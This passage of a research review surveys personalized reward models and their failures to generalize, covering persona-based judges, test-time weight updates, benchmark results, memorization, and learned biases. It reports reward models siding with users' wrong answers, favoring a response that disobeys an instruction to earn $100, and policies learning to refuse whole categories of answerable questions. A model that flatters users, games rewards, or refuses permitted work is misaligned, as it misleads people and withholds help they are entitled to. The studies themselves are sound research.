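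A language model can also describe the user's tastes in words. Ryan and colleagues' SynthesizeMe prompts a language model to guess which answer a user preferred and explain why. It keeps the explanations that came with correct guesses and tests which sets best predict the same user's other choices. It then uses the best set to write a persona, which might describe someone who values structured answers and several perspectives. The judge receives this persona and some of the user's past choices.

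Ryan and colleagues tested SynthesizeMe on PRISM and on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. They split the data by user and kept only questions on which tastes might differ. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge, accuracy rose from 53.7% to 61.6% on Chatbot Arena and from 52.8% to 55.2% on PRISM. On Chatbot Arena, each additional choice from the user added about 0.8 points.

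The persona may contribute little. On Chatbot Arena, a 70-billion-parameter judge scored 53.7% with the persona alone, less than the 56.7% it scored with no personal information. With past choices, it scored 62.0% with or without the persona. Similarly, Databricks found that guidelines without examples could make a judge worse. However, the persona alone did help the smaller judge.

The researchers also checked the personas against what PRISM participants had said they wanted from a chatbot. A language model rated 56% of the largest model's personas a strong match for the right person, but it also rated about 47% a strong match for someone chosen at random, which suggests that much of their content would apply to almost anyone.

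In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write better personas. The model reads three of a user's past choices, writes a persona suited to the current question, turns the persona into a weighted list of criteria and scores the answers against the list. The researchers rewarded it in training for correct predictions and for criteria that matched the user's preferences. The 8-billion-parameter version reached 72.7% on Chatbot Arena and 65.3% on PRISM.

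Accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose from 59.8% with one choice per user to 64.6% with two and 72.7% with three, and was 72.5% with four. The researchers suggest that three choices are the minimum for seeing a consistent pattern. That may be true of this benchmark, but it doesn't show that three are enough in general. Twenty verdicts on support replies left several rules tied, and three choices will usually leave more.

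P-GenRM can also score an answer several times and average the scores, including some based on the tastes of similar users. Averaging sixteen scores for the user with eight from similar users raised accuracy on Chatbot Arena to 75.9%. Eight scores from similar users alone gave only 66.9%, and raising similar users' share to half lowered accuracy to 72.6%. Averaging probably removes some random error, but it also pulls the score towards other people's tastes where they differ from the user's.

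### Updating weights when the user's choices arrive

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, suspected that reward models learned little from a user's choices placed in their prompts. They trained models to use these choices, then swapped the labels so that every answer the user had chosen appeared as rejected and vice versa. The reversed history describes someone with the opposite tastes, so many predictions should have changed, but on average only 14% of the initially correct ones did.

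Adding the history raised accuracy on one set of training data from 48% to 97%, so the models were using it. But on test data from the same set, accuracy reached only 53%. Wang and colleagues suspect the model learned a shortcut, such as recognizing a user by the questions they had asked before. The models in this experiment had at most about a billion parameters, and larger ones may use the labels better.

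The researchers' alternative, P-TTT, updates a small set of weights from the user's choices before scoring anything new. In their simplified analysis with one adapted layer, the update changes the score of a new answer by

c · Σᵢ (kᵢ⁺ − kᵢ⁻) · k,

where k is the model's internal representation of the new answer, kᵢ⁺ and kᵢ⁻ represent the chosen and rejected answers in the user's ith choice, and c is a constant. A new answer gains score if it resembles the answers the user chose more than the ones they rejected. Swapping all the labels reverses the sign of the change, and in the experiment 78% of predictions flipped.

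P-TTT makes the model respond to which answer the user chose, but its formula doesn't include the reason for the choice. Suppose the overseer prefers warm replies about deliveries to curt replies about refunds. The score of a warm reply about a refund then depends on whether tone or subject counts for more in the model's internal representation, which the overseer doesn't control.

On three sets of simulated users, a small Qwen model with P-TTT scored 75.4%, 64.0% and 61.3%. Meta Reward Modeling, the strongest competing method on two of the sets, scored 69.6%, 59.4% and 58.2%.

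### Simulated users make personalization look easier

The tests on real people show much smaller gains. This table compares each personal method with a non-personal reward model that the same researchers trained on other people's choices. The SynthesizeMe rows give results for a trained reward model with the personas and past choices added.

| Method and data | New user's choices | Non-personal | Personal |
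|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Reward Modeling, PRISM | about 3 dialogues | 64.2% | 64.9% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, Reddit summaries | 50 | 67.8% | 69.0% |
| SynthesizeMe, Chatbot Arena | often 5 to 15 | 68.3% | 69.7% |
| SynthesizeMe, PRISM | often 5 to 15 | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| P-GenRM, Chatbot Arena | 3 | 67.2% | 72.7% |
| P-GenRM, PRISM | 3 | 63.3% | 65.3% |

The teams prepared the data differently, so the rows can't be ranked against each other. Both SynthesizeMe differences are within the margin of error. P-GenRM gained the most, but it also had extra training in how to reason about answers, so the user's three choices may not explain all of the improvement.

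Meta Reward Modeling scored 0.7 points higher than a non-personal model on PRISM. On one of Wang and colleagues' sets of simulated users, it scored almost 20 points higher. The non-personal model scored 49.9% there, no better than guessing, which left far more room to improve.

Dong and colleagues measured how much the users in their datasets disagree. In one synthetic set, whose creators deliberately gave the users opposing tastes, at least one user dissented on every pair. On the Reddit summaries, this happened on 49% of pairs, and each of the five annotators agreed with the majority at least 81% of the time. Synthetic users also never contradict themselves, as people sometimes do. Simulations can therefore show whether a method is able to learn a user's tastes, but they exaggerate how much a developer would gain by fitting a reward model to a typical person. The gain for an overseer with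 unusual tastes might fall between the two.

Barreto and colleagues also used public reward models as stand-ins for users and fitted personal weights to 50 choices from each. Their design matched or beat the non-personal model in most cases. The stand-ins reflect the averaged opinions of real groups, and the researchers had first removed the pairs on which most of the stand-ins agreed.

### Pairs that differ in one person's criteria

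If one answer in a pair is better for any user, a model can predict the user's choice without knowing anything about them. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent this. It uses 2,830 questions from LaMP-QA, a collection of posts from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites in which people explain what they want to know. Each post has a list of criteria that language models extracted and human annotators checked. Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash write one answer that met the person's criteria and another that avoided them.

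Human annotators then rated all the answers from 1 to 5. On the personal criteria, the average was above 4.8 for the chosen answers and below 1.5 for the rejected ones. The two groups were much closer in general quality. For helpfulness, the chosen answers averaged about 4.9 and the rejected ones between 4.3 and 4.6, depending on the subject. A reward model could therefore get some pairs right by scoring the more helpful answer higher.

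The best accuracy was 75.94%, by Gemini 3 Flash on questions about lifestyle and personal development. The models weren't given the user's profile by default, so this figure mostly shows how often a person's criteria coincide with general ideas of a good answer. When the researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash the person's criteria, it reached 98% to 99% across the three subject areas, so the pairs are easy for a model that has those criteria.

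Fine-tuned personal reward models did worse. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the base, PAL, which treats each user as a mixture of typical users, scored about 50%. SynthesizeMe scored between 58% and 62%, and the best method peaked at 67.6%. This is weak evidence against personalization because the researchers trained these models on Chatbot Arena, which contains different people and different questions. An ordinary non-personal reward model trained the same way scored only 58% to 61% on the same base but 69% to 71% on a smaller Llama model, so the choice of base model mattered more than most of the differences between methods.

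The researchers also showed the models each person's profile, which contains that person's earlier questions. The profiles helped the 8-billion-parameter models in 12 of 15 comparisons but lowered some scores for models built on the smaller base model. General reward models got worse when the researchers added the profile to the prompt unchanged. Their scores recovered, and often rose above the original ones, when another model first turned the profile into a list of likely criteria.

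None of this tests learning from a history of corrections, because each person appears with a single question, and their profile shows what they asked about before, not which answers they preferred. Methods such as SynthesizeMe normally learn from a user's past choices, so Ma and colleagues had to adapt them to work without those choices.

Accuracy on pairs also poorly predicted how well a reward model chooses answers. Ma and colleagues used six general reward models to pick the best of 16 answers and compared the results with the models' accuracy on the benchmark. The rank correlation was only 0.26, though this was better than for two earlier benchmarks. The model least accurate on pairs was the second best at picking answers.

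### Situations that the person never corrected

None of these studies tests whether a model fitted to one person's choices in some kinds of situation predicts that person's choices in another kind. A PRISM participant may have talked about several subjects, but Cai and colleagues didn't split the dialogues by subject. A developer could run this test on the same data by fitting a user's weights to dialogues about work and testing them on that user's dialogues about religion.

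A few tests come closer to new situations. Barreto and colleagues used their reward model to pick the best of n answers from language models that hadn't written the training answers. For simulated users, its picks beat those of the non-personal model, and the advantage grew with n. However, the prompts still came from the same dataset.

Zhang and colleagues tested P-GenRM on LaMP-QA after training it on Chatbot Arena and PRISM. Given three items from each person's history, it ranked six language models by how well they answered. Three language models supplied the reference ranking, and two of them were among the six being ranked. P-GenRM's average correlation with that ranking was 0.638, compared with 0.619 for a much larger general model. With six models to rank, the correlation in each of the three subject areas can change only in steps of about 0.057, and one step in one area is enough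 to produce the 0.019 lead in the average. Both the people and the questions differed from those in training, and the people never judged the answers themselves.

Dong and colleagues' study has the clearest evidence of what can happen in situations a person's corrections don't cover. They fitted personal reward models and tested them on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model prefers the better answer in chat, reasoning and safety. Personalization lowered safety and reasoning scores by up to 20%. The users came from the Reddit summaries and two synthetic datasets, so the result doesn't measure what ordinary users would ask for.

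One possible cause is that the user's tastes conflict with the benchmark. A user who always prefers the more informative answer may choose detailed instructions over a refusal, and an accurate model of that user would lose points on safety. This explanation could apply to the synthetic users, one of whom agreed with the majority on only 33% of pairs. It is less convincing for the five Reddit annotators, whose tastes were fairly ordinary.

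Alternatively, fitting the model to one person may have erased something it had learned earlier. That might explain a decline in reasoning, but it explains the decline in safety less well, because the reward models started from the base version of Llama 2, which had not been trained to refuse harmful requests.

Narrow data seems a more likely cause of both declines. Choices between summaries contain almost no information about whether to refuse a dangerous request or which proof is correct. The model still has to score responses in those cases, and it may do so using whatever feature explained the person's choices, such as length or tone. A developer could check this by training on the same number of choices about the same subjects, made by many people instead of one. If safety and reasoning fell just as far, the cause would be the narrow data rather than the person's tastes.

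Developers could also limit how much a personal model controls. The reward-feature model allows a handwritten safety feature, but its weight would have to stay fixed. If the developer fitted that weight to the user's choices, a few corrections that happened to favor risky answers could make it negative. Cai and colleagues suggest adding a shared safety model that filters out unsafe answers, but they haven't tested this. The filter could block dangerous instructions, but it wouldn't stop the personal model from preferring a wrong proof because it was short.

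## Reward models tested on cases unlike their training examples

A model can score well on held-out examples partly by learning the habits of the people who supplied them. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) demonstrated this with three datasets written by crowdworkers, and showed how easily a model picks up one person's way of writing. The crowdworkers didn't grade any outputs, so the study bears only indirectly on an overseer's verdicts.

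### Models that recognized who wrote an example

Two of the datasets, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, contain multiple-choice questions. In the third, MNLI, annotators read a sentence and wrote another that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither. A few people wrote most of the questions. The researchers fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, in three experiments.

Adding the annotator's ID to every example raised accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. Accuracy also rose by 1.7 points on CommonsenseQA, but that increase could be due to chance.

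Next, they trained BERT to identify the annotator from the text alone. They measured this with the F1 score, which is 1 if the model finds all of a person's examples and attributes no one else's examples to them. For the five most productive CommonsenseQA annotators, the scores were between 0.76 and 0.91. On MNLI, which had more annotators and far more examples, the scores stayed below 0.5.

The researchers tested BERT on examples from annotators who had written none of the training data. They held out five groups of five people from OpenBookQA, and accuracy on each group was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random sample of the same size. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell for about half of the groups.

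Geva and colleagues tested whether new annotators' questions were just harder. They moved 10% to 30% of one held-out person's examples into the training data and removed other examples to keep its size constant. On the two question datasets, accuracy on that person's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points, so most of the difficulty had come from the lack of that person's examples in the training data. On MNLI, accuracy barely changed.

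The parallel with an overseer is closest for edits and critiques, because the overseer writes those. If an editor rewrites every rejected reply, the approved versions all share the editor's phrasing, and a reward model could learn to reward that phrasing instead of whatever the edits fixed. As with the twenty support replies, testing the model on more examples of the same kind wouldn't reveal this. A pass or fail contains no prose, so the model can pick up the overseer's habits only from which outputs the overseer approves.

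### Memorized exceptions and over-applied rules

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied people who did grade outputs. They measured counterfactual memorization, which compares how well a reward model predicts a verdict when that verdict was in its training data and when it wasn't:

CM = E[p(chosen beats rejected) | pair in training] − E[p(chosen beats rejected) | pair held out].

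To estimate the two averages, they trained the same small Llama model on 25 different subsets of the data. Each pair was in the training data for 20 of the models and held out from the other five. If the 20 models give the chosen answer a 90% chance of winning, on average, and the other five give it 30%, the pair's memorization score is 0.6, and the models favor the chosen answer only if they were trained on that pair. If both averages are 90%, the score is zero, because the models have learned a rule from other pairs that also covers this one.

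The researchers did this for about 58,000 pairs from PRISM and 137,000 from a second collection of chats called Community. They labeled each answer with 84 features, such as its length, its politeness and whether it complied with the request. Then they fitted another model to find out which features were associated with memorization.

Some of what the reward models memorized had little to do with answer quality. The answers in PRISM came from 21 chatbots, and the reward models learned to favor the style of the more popular ones. They then had to memorize the cases where someone preferred a less popular chatbot's answer. In Community, they memorized the choices of one group of less-educated users, almost all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment. The reward models received only conversations, so they must have distinguished this group by its prompts and choices.

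They also memorized many pairs in which the user rated one answer far above the other. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this a waste of capacity. A model can lower its training penalty by widening the score gaps on pairs it already gets right, without learning anything about the difficult ones.

On unseen pairs, the reward models relied too heavily on two simple rules, favoring longer or more complex answers and favoring answers that complied with the request. When a person had preferred a refusal or a very brief answer, sometimes a single word, the models often predicted this preference correctly only after training on that pair.

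For an overseer who likes one-word answers, this means a reward model could reproduce every verdict in its training data and still score longer answers higher on new questions, because there it follows a rule that suits most other users. The risk is greatest for personal reward models that developers train mostly on other people's choices. If the training data came only from this overseer, it would not contain a conflicting majority preference.

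These results are associations, and the estimates are noisy because each pair had only five held-out models. The researchers also split the data by user, so whenever a pair was held out, the same user's other choices were held out too. Some of the apparent memorization could therefore reflect personal taste that the model had no chance to learn. However, memorization scores varied much more within users than between them, which suggests that personal taste isn't the main explanation.

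### How a slight leaning becomes a strong one

A shortcut can be much stronger in a reward model than in the verdicts the model was trained on. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined a sample of 2,500 comparisons from a dataset used to train several leading reward models. When only one of the two answers contained technical jargon, annotators chose that answer 54.4% of the time. When only one used lists or similar formatting, they chose it 65.5% of the time.

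The researchers then rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. The five features were length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and excessive agreement with the user. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority verdict with the choices of four reward models trained on the dataset. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's more than half the time. Across all five features, having more of the feature correlated weakly and negatively with human preference (−0.12 on average) but positively with the preference of a reward model (+0.36 on average).

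Some of the models' strong preferences were not mistakes. For example, the models chose the version with list formatting 89.5% of the time, and people usually preferred it too. The people who judged the rewritten pairs had not labeled the training data, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the models amplified any one person's errors.

Part of the growth may come from how a system turns scores into choices. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a 54.4% preference for jargon corresponds to a score gap of only about 0.18. But if two answers differ only in jargon, a system that picks the higher-scoring answer will choose the one with jargon every time, even if the reward model learned the annotators' slight preference accurately.

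Later reward models still have such biases. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the one that led a major leaderboard at the time. They also tried a simple repair. They took the average internal state of the model for answers with a feature, such as verbosity, and subtracted the average for answers without it. The difference, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p. They then removed that direction from the model's internal state h before computing the score:

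h′ = h − (p · h)p.

| Bias | Result across the five reward models | Effect of the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Length | An older model favored long answers, while several newer ones penalized them | Reduced the bias |
| Expressed uncertainty | Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer began with a hedge | Reduced the bias |
| Position | Results shifted by 2% to 28% depending on where the correct option appeared | Reduced the bias in three models |
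| Agreement with the user | Models sided with a user's wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time, on questions they otherwise got right | Also removed helpful agreement |
| Style of particular language models | Scores had a correlation of about 0.1 with a model's typical style, and 0.2 to 0.4 for some models | No simple repair expected to work |

The length result shows how a correction can overshoot. The test used math questions and compared a wrong answer of about 184 words with two correct ones, of about 171 and 477 words. The newer models were more likely to reject the correct answer when it was long. Their developers had curated the training data to discourage a preference for length, and this seems to have taught the models to prefer short answers instead. An overseer who keeps marking down rambling replies might accidentally teach a reward model the same preference.

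Removing the length direction raised accuracy modestly, from 62.1% to 62.8%, when Fein and colleagues used the reward models to pick the best of 64 answers to new math questions.

Another approach is to look for shortcuts during training. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) changed superficial properties of each chosen answer, such as its formatting or tone, and measured how much its lead over the rejected answer changed. It then gave less weight to pairs whose lead depended heavily on these properties. On the hard part of a benchmark called RM-Bench, where guessing scores 50%, a reward model built on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 41.3% with ordinary training and 50.0% with the new method. A model twice the size improved from 49.8% to 54.4%.

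This method assumes that tone and formatting are irrelevant, but an overseer may care about them. If the overseer dislikes exclamation marks, the method could discount the corrections that show this. When there are only a few corrections, it would be safer for the developer to run the test without changing any weights, then ask the overseer about the pairs that depended most on superficial properties.

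### From Python to American history

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, ran a much broader test of unfamiliar cases. They built 69 distribution shifts, each pairing a source dataset for training with a different target dataset for testing. The reward model had to pick the response that better followed an instruction from two options. Some shifts changed the subject, language or difficulty, and others tested for particular mistakes. Most of the results come from LLaMA-30B, a Meta model from 2023.

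A low score on the target might mean that the model generalized badly or that it wasn't capable of the task at all. The researchers therefore defined elicitation as

El = S / T,

where S is accuracy on the target after training on the source, and T is the best accuracy they could get by training on the target itself. In some cases they cleaned the target data before measuring T, so that the model couldn't exploit an obvious cue. After training on Python programming problems, the model scored 84% on questions about US history, with an elicitation of 87%. T must have been about 97%, so the programming data had brought out most of the model's ability to judge history answers.

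Elicitation can make weak results look better than they are. With the same T, random guessing would score 50/97, or about 52%. The researchers therefore also compared each result with a simple rule that requires no training, choosing the response with the lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and it tends to be low for text that resembles the model's pretraining data. If Z is the rule's accuracy on the target, the differential elicitation is (S − Z)/T.

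The probes show that the model had not learned to judge whether a response follows instructions, despite its good result on history. In one probe, the responder was instructed not to do something but was also told that doing it would earn $100. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often preferred the response that disobeyed. They also preferred accurate answers when the instruction asked for inaccurate ones, and they gave high scores to common human misconceptions. These responses are the wrong ones to prefer, but they resemble what a person on the internet might write.

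Across the target datasets, LLaMA-30B agreed with the low-perplexity rule on 70% of examples but picked the correct response, as its developers had trained it to do, on only 66%.

One explanation is that the model learned low perplexity as a shortcut, since the rule was correct 78% of the time in the source datasets for ordinary shifts. If so, reward models should follow the rule more closely when it works better on their training data, but Clymer and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.2). They suggest instead that training makes reward models rely on features that are common in pretraining data, such as a helpful or agreeable persona, and that these features happen to go with low perplexity. They consider their evidence for this weak.

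Larger models did better on ordinary shifts but, on average, no better on the probes. The larger models' mistakes also overlapped more with those of the low-perplexity rule. The models tested had only 3 to 30 billion parameters and are now old, so this trend may not hold for current models.

The researchers then chose 15 of the hardest shifts as a benchmark and tried several methods from interpretability, the study of models' internal workings. These methods look for a direction in a model's internal states that separates good responses from bad ones. The best, Mass Mean Shift, used the difference between two averages, the same calculation that Fein and colleagues later used to find directions to remove. Its average differential elicitation was 12%, compared with 4% for ordinary fine-tuning and a practical ceiling of 48%. It still performed near or below chance on 6 of the 15 shifts.

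The comparison was unfair to ordinary fine-tuning, because the researchers had selected shifts on which it did badly. On examples like those in training, it reached 94% accuracy, compared with 86% for Mass Mean Shift. A developer who chose a method by its accuracy on such examples would have picked fine-tuning, which generalized worse.

### Habits that the overseer did not supply

A reward model's mistake on an unfamiliar case may come from a tendency it learned from the overseer's examples, or from one it acquired in pretraining and falls back on when the examples don't cover the case. Suppose an overseer correctly judges 50 ordinary replies, none of which mentions a bribe. If the reward model then favors a response that disobeys an instruction in order to earn $100, the overseer has made no error, and judging the 50 replies more carefully wouldn't have prevented the mistake.

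Clymer and colleagues point out that a reward model's final layer starts with random values, so swapping the labels for good and bad responses would reverse its preferences. Pretraining alone therefore can't determine which response scores higher. It does influence which distinction the model uses when several fit the overseer's verdicts, but the verdicts determine which side of that distinction gets the higher score.

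Christian and colleagues measured this influence by training reward models from either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, using the same comparisons and settings. They had each model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Gemma-based models gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", while Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom.

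With about 77,000 comparisons, the difference narrowed early in training but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. Overcoming most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and in a test with Qwen-based models, 100,000 weren't enough. One overseer would make only a tiny fraction of that many corrections, and few of them would concern love or freedom.

The original language models had the same leanings before any preference training. Gemma assigned higher probability to words about relationships as answers, and Llama assigned higher probability to words about achievement. This is consistent with GENIES, where reward models tended to favor text that the pretrained model would have predicted.

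AI judges show a similar pattern. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) examined panels of judges built on different families of language models and found that the judges favored responses from their own family. On average, a judge assigned about twice as much probability to each word fragment in those responses as in responses from other families. Adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated family preference by 61%, although this doesn't prove that predictability caused the preference. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant makes its writing more predictable but barely increases its preference for predictable writing when it acts as a judge, so this training doesn't seem to be the main source of that preference.

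Pretraining may not be the only source, though, because human preference data also tends to favor familiar text. An overseer could share this leaning without realizing it. A developer can check by measuring the perplexity of the outputs the overseer compared. If the overseer chose the more predictable of two otherwise equally good outputs about half the time, but the reward model chooses it 80% of the time on similar new pairs, the habit probably came from the pretrained model. If the overseer chose it 60% of the time, the reward model has amplified the overseer's own leaning.

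### Preferences stated in the prompt

One way to fill the gaps is to state the preference in the prompt. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested how well reward models respond to such prompts. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses that differed in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. They then wrote a separate prompt to suit each response. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asked for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation suited to a safety workshop for teenagers.

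A reward model cannot do well on this test by applying the same general preferences to every prompt, because each of the four responses is right for one prompt and wrong for the other three. A model that always ranked the responses in the same order would get exactly 50% of the pairs right and choose the right response out of four 25% of the time.

The best of 24 reward models got 69.97% of the pairs right. A 235-billion-parameter Qwen model that ranked all four responses in a single list did best at choosing among them, with 49.27% correct. The models were clearly using the prompts, but even the best one chose the wrong response from the four about half the time.

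Rewording a prompt also changed the results. Zhou and Li wrote each prompt in three ways with the same meaning and checked whether a model ranked the four responses identically each time. The large Qwen model did so in only 16.34% of cases. An 8-billion-parameter reward model that scored each response separately picked the best of the four almost as often as the Qwen model, at 49.16%, and kept the same ranking in 57.95% of cases. Consistency alone isn't enough, since a model that ignored the prompt would always keep the same ranking.

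The researchers manually checked a fifth of the tasks, but language models wrote all the prompts and responses, so results with real users might differ. The benchmark also gives the reward model the user's preferences, whereas a model fitted to one overseer's corrections has to infer them. Newer judges may do better. Gemini 3 Flash did better with the stated criteria in Personalized RewardBench, but those criteria described what an answer should contain, which may be easier to check than differences in style.

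### Policies trained in one domain and tested in another

In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained Llama and OLMo models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on preferences from one domain and tested them in another. Because they tested finished policies instead of reward models, their results combine what the models learned from the preference data with how the policies generalized.

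In the first test, the models learned from human preferences about summaries of Reddit posts and then summarized news articles. An AI judge compared their summaries with reference summaries. One of the models, Llama, was trained with DPO, a method that learns directly from preferences without a separate reward model. It won 89.9% of the time on Reddit posts and 58.1% on news. Karouzos and colleagues interpret the 32-point gap as over-specialization.

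However, Llama already had a gap of 29 points before the training, when it won 45.0% of the time on Reddit posts and 16.0% on news. Training raised these win rates by about 45 and 42 points, so most of the benefit carried over to news. GRPO, which does use a reward model, had a gap of only 4 points, mainly because it did much worse than DPO on Reddit posts. On news it won 58.8% of the time, almost the same as DPO. The size of the gap is therefore a poor measure of how well a method generalizes.

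OLMo provides better evidence of over-specialization. Before training, its win rates on Reddit posts and news differed by less than 3 points. After fine-tuning on examples from both domains and DPO on the Reddit preferences, it won 87.8% of the time on Reddit posts and 66.9% on news.

The second test moved from an engineering forum to a cooking forum. The win rates barely changed, but the answers had an engineer's style. Someone asked why cooks put chopped vegetables under a roasting turkey, and guessed that it was for flavor or to stop the fat from burning. The trained model's answer was mostly about how the vegetables keep juices in the pan and prevent smoke and fires. Before preference training, its answer was that they flavor the gravy.

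A general-purpose judge rated answers as helpful even when their style was wrong for the forum. When the researchers instructed the judge to penalize such answers, the DPO model's win rate fell from 61.5% to 57.6%. The drop is small, but it shows how a habit from the training examples can spread to a new subject without affecting the usual score.

The most effective way to improve results in the new domain was to create artificial preferences there. The researchers had a larger "teacher" language model answer prompts from the new domain, and they always labeled its answer as better than the original one. For Llama with DPO, this raised the win rate on news from 58.1% to 78.5%. But the summaries also became repetitive. About 10% followed a template that began "The article discusses", compared with 10.5% of the teacher's own summaries and about 0.2% without the artificial preferences. If a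 developer used this method to extend one overseer's corrections, the new preferences would come from the teacher rather than the overseer, and the judge's higher scores could hide this.

In the third test, Karouzos and colleagues trained models on safety preferences about cybercrime and tested them on requests involving violence and physical harm. They conclude that refusing cybercrime requests doesn't carry over to violent ones. After ordinary fine-tuning on the cybercrime examples, only 39% to 42% of the models' responses to violent requests passed an automated safety check. But the same models scored at most about 4 points higher on cybercrime requests, so they had hardly learned to handle those safely either.

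OLMo did learn this when the researchers trained it with KTO, which uses separate approvals and rejections, much like an overseer's passes and fails. The share of safe responses rose from 35.9% to 74.5% on cybercrime and from 48.2% to 76.5% on violence. Training on one kind of harm can therefore improve a model's responses to another kind that the training examples didn't cover, but the same generalization could also lead the model to refuse harmless requests.

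## How twelve rejected answers taught a model to refuse a whole category

Karouzos and colleagues trained their models on whole sets of preferences, so their results don't show how few verdicts it takes to change a model's behavior across a subject. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, traced one such change to twelve training answers. No human overseer took part, but they set the verdicts on those answers by hand, much like an overseer who keeps making the same mistake.

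### Rewards for answering and for saying "I don't know"

The policies were two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each answered short factual questions from memory or said "I don't know". The reward was 1 if the grader accepted the answer, 0 if the grader rejected it, and 0.5 for "I don't know". If the grader accepts an answer with probability p, the average reward for answering is p, so answering is better than saying "I don't know" only when p is above 0.5. Each run used 750 questions from one of three public collections for training and about 750 different questions for testing. The 814 runs used many different graders.

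One grader was an ordinary answer key. Others were AI judges about the same size as the policies. Without seeing the key, these judges estimated the probability that an answer was correct, and the answer counted as accepted if the estimate was above a threshold the researchers chose. With the threshold at 0.5, the four main judges accepted 62% to 87% of the untrained models' answers, including 18% to 55% of the wrong ones, and the policies mostly learned to keep answering.

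Yue and Vance therefore raised the cutoff until each judge accepted only 50% or 35% of the untrained answers. They also tried a milder cutoff, at which each judge accepted as many answers as the answer key does.

A strict cutoff makes some mistakes unavoidable. If a share ρ of the answers is right and the judge accepts only a share A, it must reject at least 1 − A/ρ of the right ones. On PopQA, the collection with the questions about capitals, 83% of Llama's answers were right, so a judge that accepts only 35% of them must reject at least 1 − 0.35/0.83, or 58%, of the right ones. Small differences in the judge's confidence determine which ones it rejects. The Qwen3.5 judge gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the capital of the Roman Republic but rejected it because the confidence cutoff was above 98%.

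### Mistakes about single answers

When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the policy memorized that answer for that question. On training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from its own policy 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions the difference was only 3 points, so about 9% of the effect carried over.

The researchers also built a grader whose mistakes had no pattern. It used a hash to assign an arbitrary but fixed number to each pairing of a question and a wrong answer, and rewarded 35% of the pairings. After training, it accepted 83% to 85% of its policy's wrong answers on training questions, but only 35% to 36% on new ones, the rate expected by chance. Correct verdicts on single answers hardly carried over either, correcting about one answer in a hundred on new questions.

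Mistakes about a type of question carried over to new questions far more than mistakes spread at random across types. In one experiment, the grader rejected 80% of the correct answers to eight types of question and 20% of the correct answers to the rest. Between 77% and 87% of the effect on training questions carried over to new questions. When the researchers instead applied the heavy rejections to a random half of the questions of every type, about 4% carried over. A policy can identify a question's type from its wording, but not which random half it belongs to.

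An overseer's random errors should affect only their own cases, while systematic errors should spread to similar cases. But random errors must also be rare for this to work. The answer key for one collection, NQ-open, rejected 37% to 39% of right answers, often because they were worded differently, and it did so across all kinds of question. Llama learned to answer "I don't know" to 70% of new questions, and four of six Qwen2.5 runs gave that answer to every question.

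### Capitals of former states

The judges were less confident about correct answers when the question concerned a state that no longer exists, such as Yugoslavia or South Vietnam. Yue and Vance noticed this and wrote questions about the capitals of 270 former states and 65 present-day ones, all of which they kept out of training. Before training, Llama could name the capitals of 187 of the former states and all 65 present-day ones.

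Of the capitals Llama had answered correctly before training, it refused 98% of those of former states and 1% of present-day ones after training with the Qwen3.5 judge at the 35% cut. It had named Rome as the capital of the Roman Empire in all 32 attempts before training, but afterwards it answered "I don't know". With the other three judges, it refused 89% to 94% of the former-state capitals. Strictness accounts for part of this effect, since Llama still refused 50% of them when the researchers trained it with the answer key and added enough random rejections to make policies abstain about as often.

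Only 17 of the 750 training questions asked for the capital of a former state. Llama answered twelve of them correctly before training, and the Qwen3.5 judge rejected eleven of those twelve.

### Changing only those twelve verdicts

To test whether so few verdicts could be responsible, the researchers replaced the judge with a fixed list. The list copied the Mistral judge's rejections at the 35% cut, except for the twelve former-state answers, whose verdicts the researchers chose. They repeated the test for Llama with a list copied from the Qwen3.5 judge at the milder cut. The table gives the share of known former-state capitals that the trained policies refused to name on questions they had never seen.

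| Rejected out of twelve | Llama, 35% cut | Qwen2.5, 35% cut | Llama, milder cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 15% | 5% |
| Four | 85% | 41% | not tested |
| Eight | 91% | 81% | not tested |
| Twelve | 97% | 76% | 90% |

The policies kept answering about present-day capitals, refusing at most 6% of them in any version.

The result is clearer at the milder cut. Llama refused 0% to 13% of the former-state capitals in the three runs that accepted all twelve answers, and 79% to 100% in the three that rejected them. At the 35% cut there were only two runs for each version, and the 31% is an average of 9% and 54%. Rejecting that many correct answers elsewhere can evidently make a policy refuse much of the category even when every verdict on the category itself is right.

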